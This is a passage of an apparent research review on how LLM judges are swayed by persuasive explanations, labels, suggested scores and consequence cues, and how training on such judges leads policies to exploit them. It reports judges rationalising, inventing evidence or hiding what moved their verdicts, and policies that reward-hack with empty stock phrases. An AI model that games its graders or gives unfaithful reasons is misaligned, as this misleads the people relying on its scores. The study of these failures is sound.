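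A loss of discriminability alone cannot explain these rates. If a judge kept its criterion at −0.46 but could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones at all, it would reject about 32% of each. Rejection of right answers would have risen from 23.3% to about 32%, but it fell to 12.6%.

The confidence interval is still consistent with a modest loss of discriminability. A drop of 0.16 would be nearly a third of the pooled starting *d′* of 0.54. That starting value was already low, equivalent to picking the right answer out of a right–wrong pair about 65% of the time. The formulas assume that the judge's impressions of right answers vary as much as its impressions of wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the model that drops this assumption.

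JUPE gives right and wrong answers the same treatment, but an attacker may add an explanation to a wrong answer while honest competitors add none. If the explanation makes the judge more lenient toward only the wrong answers, the judge gets worse at telling them from right ones, just as it would if it stopped seeing flaws. Based on JUPE's averages, the judges would reject an estimated 29.7% of the wrong answers, which come with plain explanations, and 23.3% of the right answers, which come with none. Discriminability across the whole batch would then be about 0.20 instead of 0.54, equivalent to picking the right answer from a pair about 56% of the time.

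*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar failure among judges that compare two answers about an image. These judges tend to favour the more informative answer. Their accuracy was above 65% when that preference was misleading in 32% of the pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in half of them. Lowering the bar for both answers can't explain this, because the judge had to choose between them.

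### Controls and exceptions

The generic text made judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of something that looks like an explanation does not account for the leniency. Support for the particular answer seems to matter. Mismatched reasoning made all 14 judges stricter, but they told right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. They rejected 74.5% of wrong answers and also 54% of right ones, so counting only the wrong answers would make the judges appear greatly improved.

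Two judges did not become more lenient under plausible explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with any explanation written for the answer, but generic text had the same effect, so the content made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's criterion also stayed close to its level under generic text, but its discriminability rose by 0.22 to 0.50 under plausible explanations. However, on a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes, it rejected 71% of wrong answers with plain explanations, down from 75%.

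Individual judges could also lose discriminability. With plain explanations, Gemini 3 Flash's *d′* fell by 0.28 while its *c* fell by only 0.06, which looks more like missing flaws than lowering its bar. A handful of verdicts can produce a change like that when there are fewer than 100 answers of each kind, but the average across judges is still a poor guide to any one of them.

The open-weight judges, which had 2 to 32 billion parameters, changed most. Their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points, compared with 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges. The researchers ran every proprietary judge at its lowest reasoning setting, so the results may overstate how much those models would shift if they had more time to check the image.

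### What greater leniency leaves open

The theory treats a verdict as a comparison between the judge's impression of an answer and a threshold for accepting it. Lowering the threshold produces the same acceptance rates as making every answer seem more convincing by the same amount, so a fall in *c* does not show that the judge noticed a flaw and decided to overlook it. If the answers seem more convincing, the judge believes the wrong answer more than it did before and may not list any flaws when asked.

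Some of the JUPE tests suggest that the judges kept using the evidence. For 11 judges, the researchers replaced the images with blank ones, and *d′* fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type. Based on these judges' average rates, the image added about 0.32 to *d′* without an explanation and 0.28 with a plain one. So the judges seem to have relied on the image nearly as much when the answer came with a plain explanation.

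The researchers also tested 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations for deliberately wrong answers lowered the rejection rate from 84% to 77%. Evidently, a judge can accept a wrong answer even when it can answer the question correctly itself. This may be due to frame inheritance, where the judge checks the answer against the explanation instead of the image. This set contained no right answers, so *c* and *d′* cannot be calculated from it.

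JUPE also measured verdicts rather than critiques. In one variation, six open-weight judges reasoned in writing before deciding. Explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 8 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 when the judges gave only a label. JUPE did not analyse whether the written reasoning mentioned the evidence against the answer, so its results don't rule out a judge keeping its *d′* while writing a worse critique.

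### Moving the bar back

Judges often lean towards acceptance even without manipulation. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, found three wrongly accepted tasks for every one wrongly rejected. Instructions can greatly change how lenient a judge is. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), changing a rubric from strict to lenient wording flipped 32–71% of four judges' verdicts, and at least 99% of those flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that a longer, more detailed prompt cut its measure of leniency from 81% to 52%, while accuracy stayed similar.

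The JUPE researchers gave ten judges persuasive explanations and tried five one-sentence additions to the judges' instructions. The values of *c* and *d′* below come from the average rates.

| Added instruction | CRR | IRR | *c* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| None, with explanation | 24.4% | 11.3% | −0.95 | 0.52 |
| Be conservative in accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% | −0.79 | 0.55 |
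| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | −0.86 | 0.51 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | −0.93 | 0.53 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | −0.94 | 0.55 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | −0.94 | 0.49 |

The instruction to be conservative worked best, but it undid only about a third of the shift. Warning the judge about the explanation had almost no effect on average. Telling the judge to work out the answer first only moved the bar a little, although it ought to improve discriminability. That was hardly a fair test, since the prompt also told judges to output only their final choice.

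The averages again hide large differences between judges. Telling Gemma 3-12B to be conservative nearly doubled its rejection of wrong answers, from 25.8% to 48.5%, but also raised its rejection of right answers from 9.8% to 24.8%. The instruction returned its bar almost exactly to where it had been without explanations and left its discriminability unchanged, with a *d′* of 0.64 both times. The same instruction did not help InternVL3.5-8B, whose rejection of wrong answers slipped from 12.5% to 11.5%. Anyone relying on such an instruction would have to test it on their own judge.

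Another option is to leave the judge alone and correct the reported results. If θ is the true share of right answers and *p* is the share that the judge accepts, then:

θ = [*p* − (1 − CRR)] / (CRR − IRR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction based on these two error rates, with confidence intervals. The correction works if the judge is always equally lenient, but manipulation changes the rates. Suppose half of a set of answers are right and all come with plain explanations. At JUPE's average rates, the judge accepts 79% of them. Correcting that figure with the rates measured without explanations gives an impossible estimate of 111% right answers. Correcting it with the rates measured with explanations gives the true figure of 50%, but the evaluator would need to know in advance what kind of text the submissions contain.

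### When an account of checking makes judges stricter

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the opposite direction. Five judges reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each wrong recommendation failed exactly one requirement, and the prompt always included a customer review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied a written account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its choice. According to the most elaborate version, the assistant had verified the requirement that the recommendation failed.

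With no account, the judges rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations. With the most detailed account, they rejected 100%, but they also rejected more correct ones. In the most susceptible judge, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, and two Claude Opus models barely changed. The wrongful rejections occurred partly because the judges could not tell which restaurant each customer review described. Labeling the reviews reduced these rejections sharply but did not eliminate them.

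Chen and colleagues also checked the judges' reasons. In 98% of correct rejections, the judge named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. This is better evidence that the judge still saw the flaw than the rejection rate alone, because a judge that rejects nearly everything will reject nearly every flawed recommendation. However, the errors were easy to find, so we can infer little from this result about flaws that are harder to find.

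The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. Chen and colleagues told their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and instructed them to verify its claims. The deciding evidence in their study was also text instead of an image. Neither study tests which difference matters.

### When the review contains the error and the score ignores it

A judge may also write down evidence of a flaw but barely lower the score for it. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), three Claude models reviewed several versions of 60 recent machine-learning papers. In one version, the researchers changed five numbers in the text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. In others, they changed one number, deleted the same five numbers, or removed the experiments section and every table. The table shows how far the average score fell below the original paper's,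 on a 100-point scale.

| Reviewer | One wrong number | Five wrong | Five deleted | No experiments or tables | Typical gap between two reviews of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

When the paper contained five wrong numbers, 92–98% of reviews quoted at least one, but the score fell by at most 3.3 points. Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers find the errors but the score hardly reflects them.

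The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A review counted as quoting a wrong number if the number appeared anywhere in its summary, weaknesses or questions, so a reviewer that repeated a false result as one of the paper's achievements would count the same as one that objected to it. In the control, 6–14% of reviews of the original paper happened to contain the same false values. It would have been more useful to measure how often those reviews quoted the true values in the same places, since that would show how much of the quoting was routine.

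The reviewers could detect the errors when they had a clean copy to compare against, which an ordinary reviewer does not have. In a pilot, a judge that saw both versions side by side preferred the original in 88–94% of pairs, and its reasons showed that it had compared the two and checked the arithmetic.

The second half of the conclusion is well supported. Haiku gave almost the same score to a paper with no experiments or tables, so its score was a poor measure of major omissions as well as wrong numbers. In a later experiment, an AI agent revised papers that contained planted errors. In a fresh review, papers that still had about three errors each scored 27.0 on average, and papers with none scored between 26.9 and 27.5.

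Nguyen and Bagci's experiment shows that a stable score is poor evidence that the critique has stayed the same, because the score may reflect very little of what the review contains. They planted errors but added no persuasion, so the experiment cannot show how manipulation affects a review.

### What the judge's activations contain

A model can also hold information about quality internally that its score doesn't reflect. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models rate 1,600 summaries of news articles on four criteria. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it gave its rating, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these down into simpler features. They then trained a probe, a small statistical model that predicts experts' ratings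 from a few dozen of the features, and tested it on 320 summaries held out from training.

The figures below are Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement with the experts. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
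| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe agreed with the experts better than the judge's own score did in seven of eight cases, although the margins for relevance were small enough to be due to chance. The probe had the advantage of being trained on the experts' ratings, which the judge was not given, so Haldar and colleagues also fitted a model to the judge's output in the same way. This improved agreement with the experts, but not to the probe's level.

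Formatting may explain the result for fluency. The rubric told judges to look for formatting problems, and the summaries were all in lower case. The judges may have marked them down for the lower case, which the experts ignored, and the probe could learn to disregard it.

A model that gives a bad score may therefore still have registered the summary's quality. Although a probe can extract this information, the evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the judge used it or could have put it into a critique. The researchers also didn't test manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the information survives when someone tries to mislead the judge.

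Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note naming an old or a powerful model as the author, and compared the activations of three open-weight judges with and without the cues. The activations differed mostly along a few directions specific to each type of cue. Subtracting such a direction moved scores back towards their original level, while random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

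This suggests that the cue shifted the score without erasing the judge's assessment of the answer. However, the restoration test used answers that a negative cue had caused to be scored lower, so it concerns judges that had become too harsh. Xu and colleagues also planted no flaws, and they measured scores, mostly from judges that gave no written reasoning. Restoring a score does not show that a judge misled into leniency could still name a flaw it had passed over.

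## Explanations that are rewritten, invented or silent about what moved the judge

Even a critique that names as many flaws as before can be a poor guide to the work. When an irrelevant cue changes, a judge may give different reasons for the same verdict. It may also describe something that isn't in the work, or follow the cue without mentioning it. Any of these can be rationalisation, which means building an explanation to support a verdict reached for other reasons. Rationalisation is hard to prove from a single critique, so researchers usually keep the work fixed, change the cue, and compare the critiques.

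### The same verdict with different reasons

*Faithful or Fabricated?* turns this test into a definition. Let *X* be the fixed text, in this case a document and two summaries of it, and let *C* be a cue such as a label saying who wrote each summary. The judge returns a ranking *r* and an explanation *e*. It is cue-invariant if:

Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*)

E[*φ*(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[*φ*(*e*) | *X*]

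The first line means that the cue does not change how likely each ranking is. The second means that the cue does not change the average of *φ*, which is any measurable feature of the explanation, such as how often it praises detail. The researchers call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that always picked the longer summary and praised its accuracy would pass a test that used author labels as the cue, even though its explanations would be worthless.

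In most of the experiments, one model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 ties, so a judge had little reason to prefer either summary. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software that extracts sentences from the document. The researchers also tried swapping the labels and replacing them with an official-looking badge that carried no information.

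To study the explanations, they kept only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict with the cue as without it. An explanation naturally changes when the verdict does, so including reversed verdicts would have mixed up the two effects. They then converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated explanation drift:

drift = (1 − cosine) / 2

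The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Identical explanations therefore have a drift of 0, and unrelated ones about 0.5. The table shows the results for judges with ordinary prompts and the cosine each result implies. In the last two rows, the researchers changed a summary's style instead of its label.

| What changed | Reported drift | Implied cosine |
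|---|---|---|
| The label or badge | 0.75 to 0.81 | −0.50 to −0.62 |
| Padding added to one summary | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.64 |
| More confident tone in one summary | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.74 to 0.64 |

The figures in the first row are very hard to believe. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their cosine similarity should be well above zero. A drift of 0.75 would put them further apart than two texts on unrelated subjects. That drift is also at least four times the drift in the style tests, where the judge read a different summary and so had more reason to write a different explanation.

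The first row may be on a different scale. If the researchers left out the division by two, the cosine would be between 0.19 and 0.25, which is low but possible. They also define a second measure, the share of explanations whose drift exceeds a threshold, and may have plotted that instead. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the embedding model, so a reader can't check. The explanations probably changed, but by an unknown amount.

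The second measure of the explanations, cue alignment, records whether an explanation's embedding is closer to a description of the label the cue favours or of the other label. Mistral 7B scored about 0.43 and Llama 3.1 8B between 0.25 and 0.35, while the other three judges scored 0.10 or less. The researchers interpret the higher scores as a sign that these two judges echoed the labels, but a score below 0.5 means that more explanations leaned away from the favoured label than towards it. The paper also gives no score for explanations written without labels, so we can't tell whether the labels raised the scores.

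It isn't clear that the judges responded to what the labels said. Without labels, they split about evenly between the two candidates. With the original labels, they chose candidate 1 in 75–100% of cases, and they did the same when the labels were swapped, which should have moved them to candidate 2. The presence of labels may have mattered more than their content, or the swap may not have worked as described. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called a tie about 98% of the time whatever the labels said.

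All five judges were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the only task was summarisation, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. The ordinary prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation, which makes after-the-fact justification more likely. Drift was lower when judges had to record their evidence first. The definition and the same-verdict comparison are still useful, but the drift figures are not a reliable estimate of how much explanations change.

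### Reviews written around a suggested score

A suggested score is a more direct cue than a label because it specifies a verdict. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested whether a suggested score changes the evidence in a review as well as the score. They used 98 health research papers that a British university had assessed internally, with reports from two to four specialists on each. A model reviewed every paper without a suggested score, then again after being told that a specialised model had given the paper a certain score from 1 to 4. In the main comparison, that score was really the specialists' rounded average, so the cue was accurate.

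Most of the text analysis covers Llama 3.1 8B, which produced 294 pairs of reviews. The table shows the median change in the share of each kind of sentence.

| First score | Score after the suggestion | Change in the review, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Corrected | Strengths +5.6, weaknesses −3.3 |
| Too low | Still too low | Strengths +2.1, weaknesses −0.4 |
| Too high | Corrected | Novelty −6.4, weaknesses of method +2.2 |
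| Too high | Still too high | Novelty +4.3, weaknesses of method −0.1 |

When the score moved, the review tended to move with it. Preiss and Yang conclude that a suggested score can steer the reasons a model gives. That is plausible, but chance could also produce this pattern, because the table sorts reviews by whether the score changed and the model's output varied from run to run. A review that happens to turn out more favourable will usually come with a higher score, even if the model ignores the suggestion.

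Other results suggest there was a lot of this random variation. Llama 3.1 8B scored the paper correctly in 144 of the 294 first reviews, but got 51 of those 144 wrong after it was given the correct score. In a separate test, Preiss and Yang suggested each of the four possible scores in turn, and the model's final score matched the suggestion 31.9% of the time, which they point out is far from simple copying. A model that ignored the suggestions would match them 25% of the time, so this one barely followed them.

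The much larger Llama 3.1 405B followed the correct score more closely, and its accuracy rose from 64% to 84%. The link between corrected scores and changed reviews also appeared in five of the six other combinations of model and prompt. The effect is probably real, but the main experiment is not a good guide to its size.

The most worrying result is that, when the suggestion corrected the scores of papers the models had first overrated, their reviews still missed most of the reasons for the lower score. A second model, Qwen3 32B, checked how well the reviews covered the weaknesses that the specialists had listed, counting partial coverage as half. Coverage was 24% where the suggestion had brought the score down to the right level and 20% where the score was still too high. The reviews covered strengths much better, at 76–79% of those the specialists had listed for papers that the models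 had first underrated. Nobody checked Qwen's annotations against human ones, but it would take a great many mistakes to produce such a large gap between strengths and weaknesses.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, prompt and sampling setting to account for random variation. Some prompts described the work as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about quality. These prompts lowered the ratings of seven of the eight judges by 0.03 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most affected judge, the share of work that passed fell by 22 percentage points. These results cover ratings and pass decisions, so they show that a meaningless score can change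 a judge's verdict but not how it affects the judge's reasons.

### Reasoning that the student never wrote

Drift can be harmless if each new explanation is true. Invented support is worse, because anyone who acts on the critique will be relying on something false. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) reports clear examples from a test of Qwen 2.5 72B as a grader of short science answers. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, then chose one of five labels, such as correct, partially correct or irrelevant, and added a brief justification.

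In one test, Deng and colleagues replaced every student's answer with the same generic word. The judge should have called all of these answers irrelevant, but it marked 4.6% correct and 5% partially correct. One of the answers marked correct was to a question about the masses of the liquids in two cups. The judge wrote that the student "correctly explains" that the masses would be the same because the liquids had the same concentration, although the student's answer contained no explanation. The researchers think the judge supplied the explanation from the question and the reference answer. The word also happened to fit the topic, which may have contributed to the error.

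The 9.6% is the rate of undeserved credit. The researchers say this kind of reconstruction was the main cause, but they base that on reading examples and give no count of invented justifications. The paper also gives the size of the test as 1,000 answers in one place and 500 in another.

Open manipulation worked less well than the empty word. When the researchers replaced the answers with a passage praising its own quality and asking for a top score, the judge rejected it 95.2% of the time. Most of the remaining failures differed from those caused by the empty word. In the example given, the judge accurately wrote that the text only commented on the quality of an answer and did not answer the question, but it still awarded partial credit. A reader could overrule that grade from the justification alone, but would have to look up the student's answer to know that anything was wrong with the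 justification about the two cups.

Judges can also invent faults. In another test, a student had correctly explained why topaz was the hardest of several minerals, and software replaced words in the answer with supposed synonyms until it was barely grammatical. The judge rejected the garbled version, partly on the grounds that the student had named quartz, a word that appeared nowhere in it. The rejection may have been reasonable, but the feedback would have baffled the student.

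Other researchers have found invented reasons without any manipulation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that judges may misdescribe responses, make up flaws or change the task they are supposed to be grading. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) describes several cases of a model justifying its rating with evidence it had not been given. Neither paper reports how often this happens. By contrast, *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) spot-checked Grok's feedback on software engineering students' work and found no factual errors. It suggests that hallucination may no longer be a serious problem in the latest models for this kind of task.

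These findings are compatible, because the software engineering students had handed in real work, whereas Deng and colleagues gave an older model almost nothing to describe. A judge may be most likely to invent details when it has a strong expectation of what the work should contain and the work itself contains little. A misleading cue can also lead to invention. When Brown and colleagues overturned verdicts with a false expert note, the judge sometimes made up evidence that agreed with the note. Neither experiment shows how often an ordinary persuasive passage makes a current judge invent support.

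### Verdicts that follow a label the judge doesn't mention

A judge can also follow a cue without mentioning it in its reasons. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) measured both how verdicts changed and whether the explanations mentioned the cue. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better item in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt gave each item either a date of writing (1950 or 2025) or a type of author. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the comparison again.

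When the first of two factual answers had the 2025 label, GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, compared with 42% when it had the 1950 label. Both judges also favoured human authors over language models and language models over unknown sources. The judges' written reasons cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned a label.

The paper defines its verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but it calculates the rate as the difference between two selection rates, as in the example above. If the swap changed 35 of 100 verdicts in the expected direction and 5 in the other, the difference would be 30 points, although 40% of the verdicts had flipped. The published figures are therefore the minimum share of verdicts that flipped.

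*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the date-label results for five of the judges. "Named" is the share of explanations that mentioned the date.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Named | Stories: shift | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
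| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories but never mentioned a date. The GPT-4o figures are the same as in the earlier paper, so they should not count as a replication.

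The title overstates the case, since two of the judges often mentioned the date when they compared factual answers. They mentioned the author's education even more often, in 76% of explanations of factual verdicts for Qwen3 and 58% for Gemma 3. But on the stories, Qwen3 mentioned education only 13% of the time, even though it shifted by 74 points towards authors labelled as educated.

Perhaps judges mention a label when it sounds like a respectable reason. An explanation of a scientific fact from 1950 may well be out of date, so the year is a credible reason to give for a verdict on it. The year is a much weaker reason to prefer a story. This would account for the difference between the two kinds of task, but it also means that the date was not completely irrelevant to the factual answers. The author's age is a cleaner test. On the stories, no judge ever mentioned it, although Claude 3 Haiku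 shifted by 29 points towards older authors and Qwen3 by 20.

Gender labels give a rough idea of how much of this could be noise. They moved verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no judge mentioned them. With only 100 pairs of each kind, other shifts of that size deserve little weight, but the shifts for dates and education are much larger.

An explanation can also mention a cue that had little effect on the verdict. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Anyone who searched those explanations for signs of bias would have flagged ethnicity and missed the author's age, which Qwen3 never mentioned even though it moved the factual verdicts by 17 points.

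The prompt made judges less likely to mention the cues that influenced them. It told them to consider correctness and clarity, and asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better. A judge that followed those instructions would write about correctness and clarity regardless of what had influenced its choice. It also had to output its choice before its reason. The experiments establish that short justifications like these leave out influential cues, but not that a judge would deny the influence if asked directly.

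### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunity to mention a cue. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with one sentence added to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the judge. The sentence said that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. Someone who controls only a submission could not normally add this cue, so the experiment is more relevant to operators who tell a judge what their evaluation is for.

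The judges became more lenient on the whole, although Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make them stricter. The largest drop on the two safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release.

The typical effect was much smaller than 9.8 points. The paper reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the consequence, but averaging the figures in its full results for the same two benchmarks gives only 0.3 to 2.6. The largest drop did not recur on the second benchmark, where the same judge, given the same sentence, became 2.4 points stricter on subtly harmful responses. Most of the individual changes were towards leniency, so the effect is probably real, but it is modest.

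In some of the results, the judge seems to have become more lenient. When the prompt mentioned retraining, Qwen 2.5 72B flagged fewer subtly harmful responses on the first benchmark, down from 38.7% to 32.7%, and also fewer safe ones, down from 10% to 7.3%. It distinguished harmful from safe responses about equally well both times, with a discriminability of about 1.0, but its criterion shifted toward leniency, from −0.78 to −0.95.

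Gupta and colleagues claim that DeepSeek-R1 never acknowledged the consequences in its reasoning. They searched its reasoning in 4,560 judgments for a list of keywords and found none. They studied only this judge's reasoning, and they note that a judge could register the sentence without writing about it.

The zero itself is doubtful, because the list includes ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". A model that reasons thousands of times about chemical hazards and other harmful requests would almost certainly use one of them, even if it ignored the added sentence. A count of zero suggests that the search did not run on the full reasoning or did not work as described. The number of judgments is also uncertain, because the results table for this judge adds up to 3,460. The experiment is reasonable evidence that consequences can soften verdicts, but weak evidence that the judge's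 reasoning hides their influence.

### Whether a useful critique must report its own causes

Some readers will object that an explanation can be useful without revealing what moved the judge. A mechanic who says the brakes are worn gives useful information if that's true, even if the mechanic only checked them on a hunch. Similarly, a critique can name real flaws and leave out what tipped the verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) takes a similar view in training judges. It rates a rationale by whether it gives valid and well-supported reasons for the verdict, without comparing it to a reference explanation.

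The objection is a good one for an author who wants to improve a piece of work. If the critique lists only real flaws and misses none that matter, the author has little reason to care that an irrelevant label also affected the score. Neither label study checked whether the judges' stated reasons were true of the texts, so the results show that the explanations left out something that affected the decision, but not that they were bad critiques.

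But the objection doesn't apply to invented reasons, which are false whatever caused them. It is also weak if the cue changes which true things the judge says. If a suggested score leads a reviewer to stress the work's strengths, the author will get a different list of things to fix.

A judge's explanation can also be true but give a poor reason for the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone says that their presentation went terribly. The judge rightly prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic one uses a bulleted list. The response does contain a list, so the critique is accurate, but an author would learn nothing from it about how to answer a distressed person.

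Lai and colleagues measured how often judges evaluating unmanipulated work reached the right verdict but gave reasons that missed the main points of a reference explanation. This happened in 1.6% to 62.4% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, but it had an advantage because it also wrote the reference explanations and decided whether other judges' reasons matched them. Without it, the lowest rate is 3.4%, for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Stronger models generally did better. As with Wang and colleagues' measure, some of the mismatches may have been good reasons that the reference left out.

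The objection is weakest for close comparisons, where a judge can say something true in favor of either side. Suppose one essay has a clearer structure and another has better examples. A judge picks whichever essay carries an expert's name and praises its real strength. A careful check against the essays would find the critique accurate whichever essay won, but swapping the names would reverse the verdict.

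## What happens when a model is trained on a judge that can be misled

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the manipulative content, and its effect ended with a single verdict or critique. When developers train a model on a judge's scores, the model learns to write whatever raises those scores, including text that misleads the judge, even if nobody intends it to.

### How the loop reinforces a judge's mistakes

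Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, often eight.
2. The judge reads each response, sometimes writes a critique, and gives a score.
3. Software compares each score with the rest of the group.
4. The software adjusts the policy so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

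The comparison in step 3 gives each response an advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here *r* is the response's score. If the judge only accepts or rejects, a group of eight gives these advantages:

| Responses accepted | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
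| 7 of 8 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

The calculation doesn't depend on why the judge accepted a response. If seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and the judge wrongly accepts the eighth, that wrong answer gets the strongest reinforcement in the table.

The critique doesn't appear in the calculation either. It can affect the policy only through the score, unless developers also use it to revise the work or reward the judge for writing it. Those two cases come later in this section.

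*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed, in which the policy stopped solving problems and instead wrote stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted these phrases even though it had the correct answers to compare them with. The researchers then tried ten trivial responses, including single punctuation marks, on other judges. On one set of general questions, the most effective response fooled Llama 3 70B 80% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, and Claude 4 Sonnet 4%. These figures cover only the judges' verdicts and don't measure the quality of their critiques.

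This weakness is fairly easy to reduce. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 examples used to train judges. Two judges trained on the larger set accepted almost none of the trivial responses, although the bigger judge still accepted several of them 4–5% of the time on another benchmark. Some newer judges barely have the problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty response, and Qwen3.6 35B accepted essentially only one kind.

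### Which mistakes a policy finds

A judge's mistake can harm training only if the policy triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated exposure, which is how often the policy writes a certain kind of response multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Each of their training steps had 256 responses. If 2% of responses are a certain empty phrase and the judge accepts 60% of them, the judge rewards the phrase about three times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6).

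In 36 main runs with seven judges, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems. The policy adopted an empty response in 12 runs, and the first one it adopted always had the highest exposure. That response was also the one the judge accepted most readily in only six of the 12 runs, so testing the judge alone would have predicted the wrong loophole in the other six.

Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 samples naturally contained one of these responses, so the researchers planted them in its earlier training data. Without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment is good evidence about which loophole a policy exploits first, but it doesn't show how often a policy would find one in ordinary training.

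A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it was safe to train on. Models trained on the more accurate of two closely related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, while models trained on the other did so in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept some of the empty responses.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, a response that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to receive a reward, so it gets a large advantage, which Lyu and colleagues put at about 2.6 times what the same response would get on easy problems. Unfortunately, hard problems are also where developers have the most to gain from training.

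### Answers that become more convincing but no more correct

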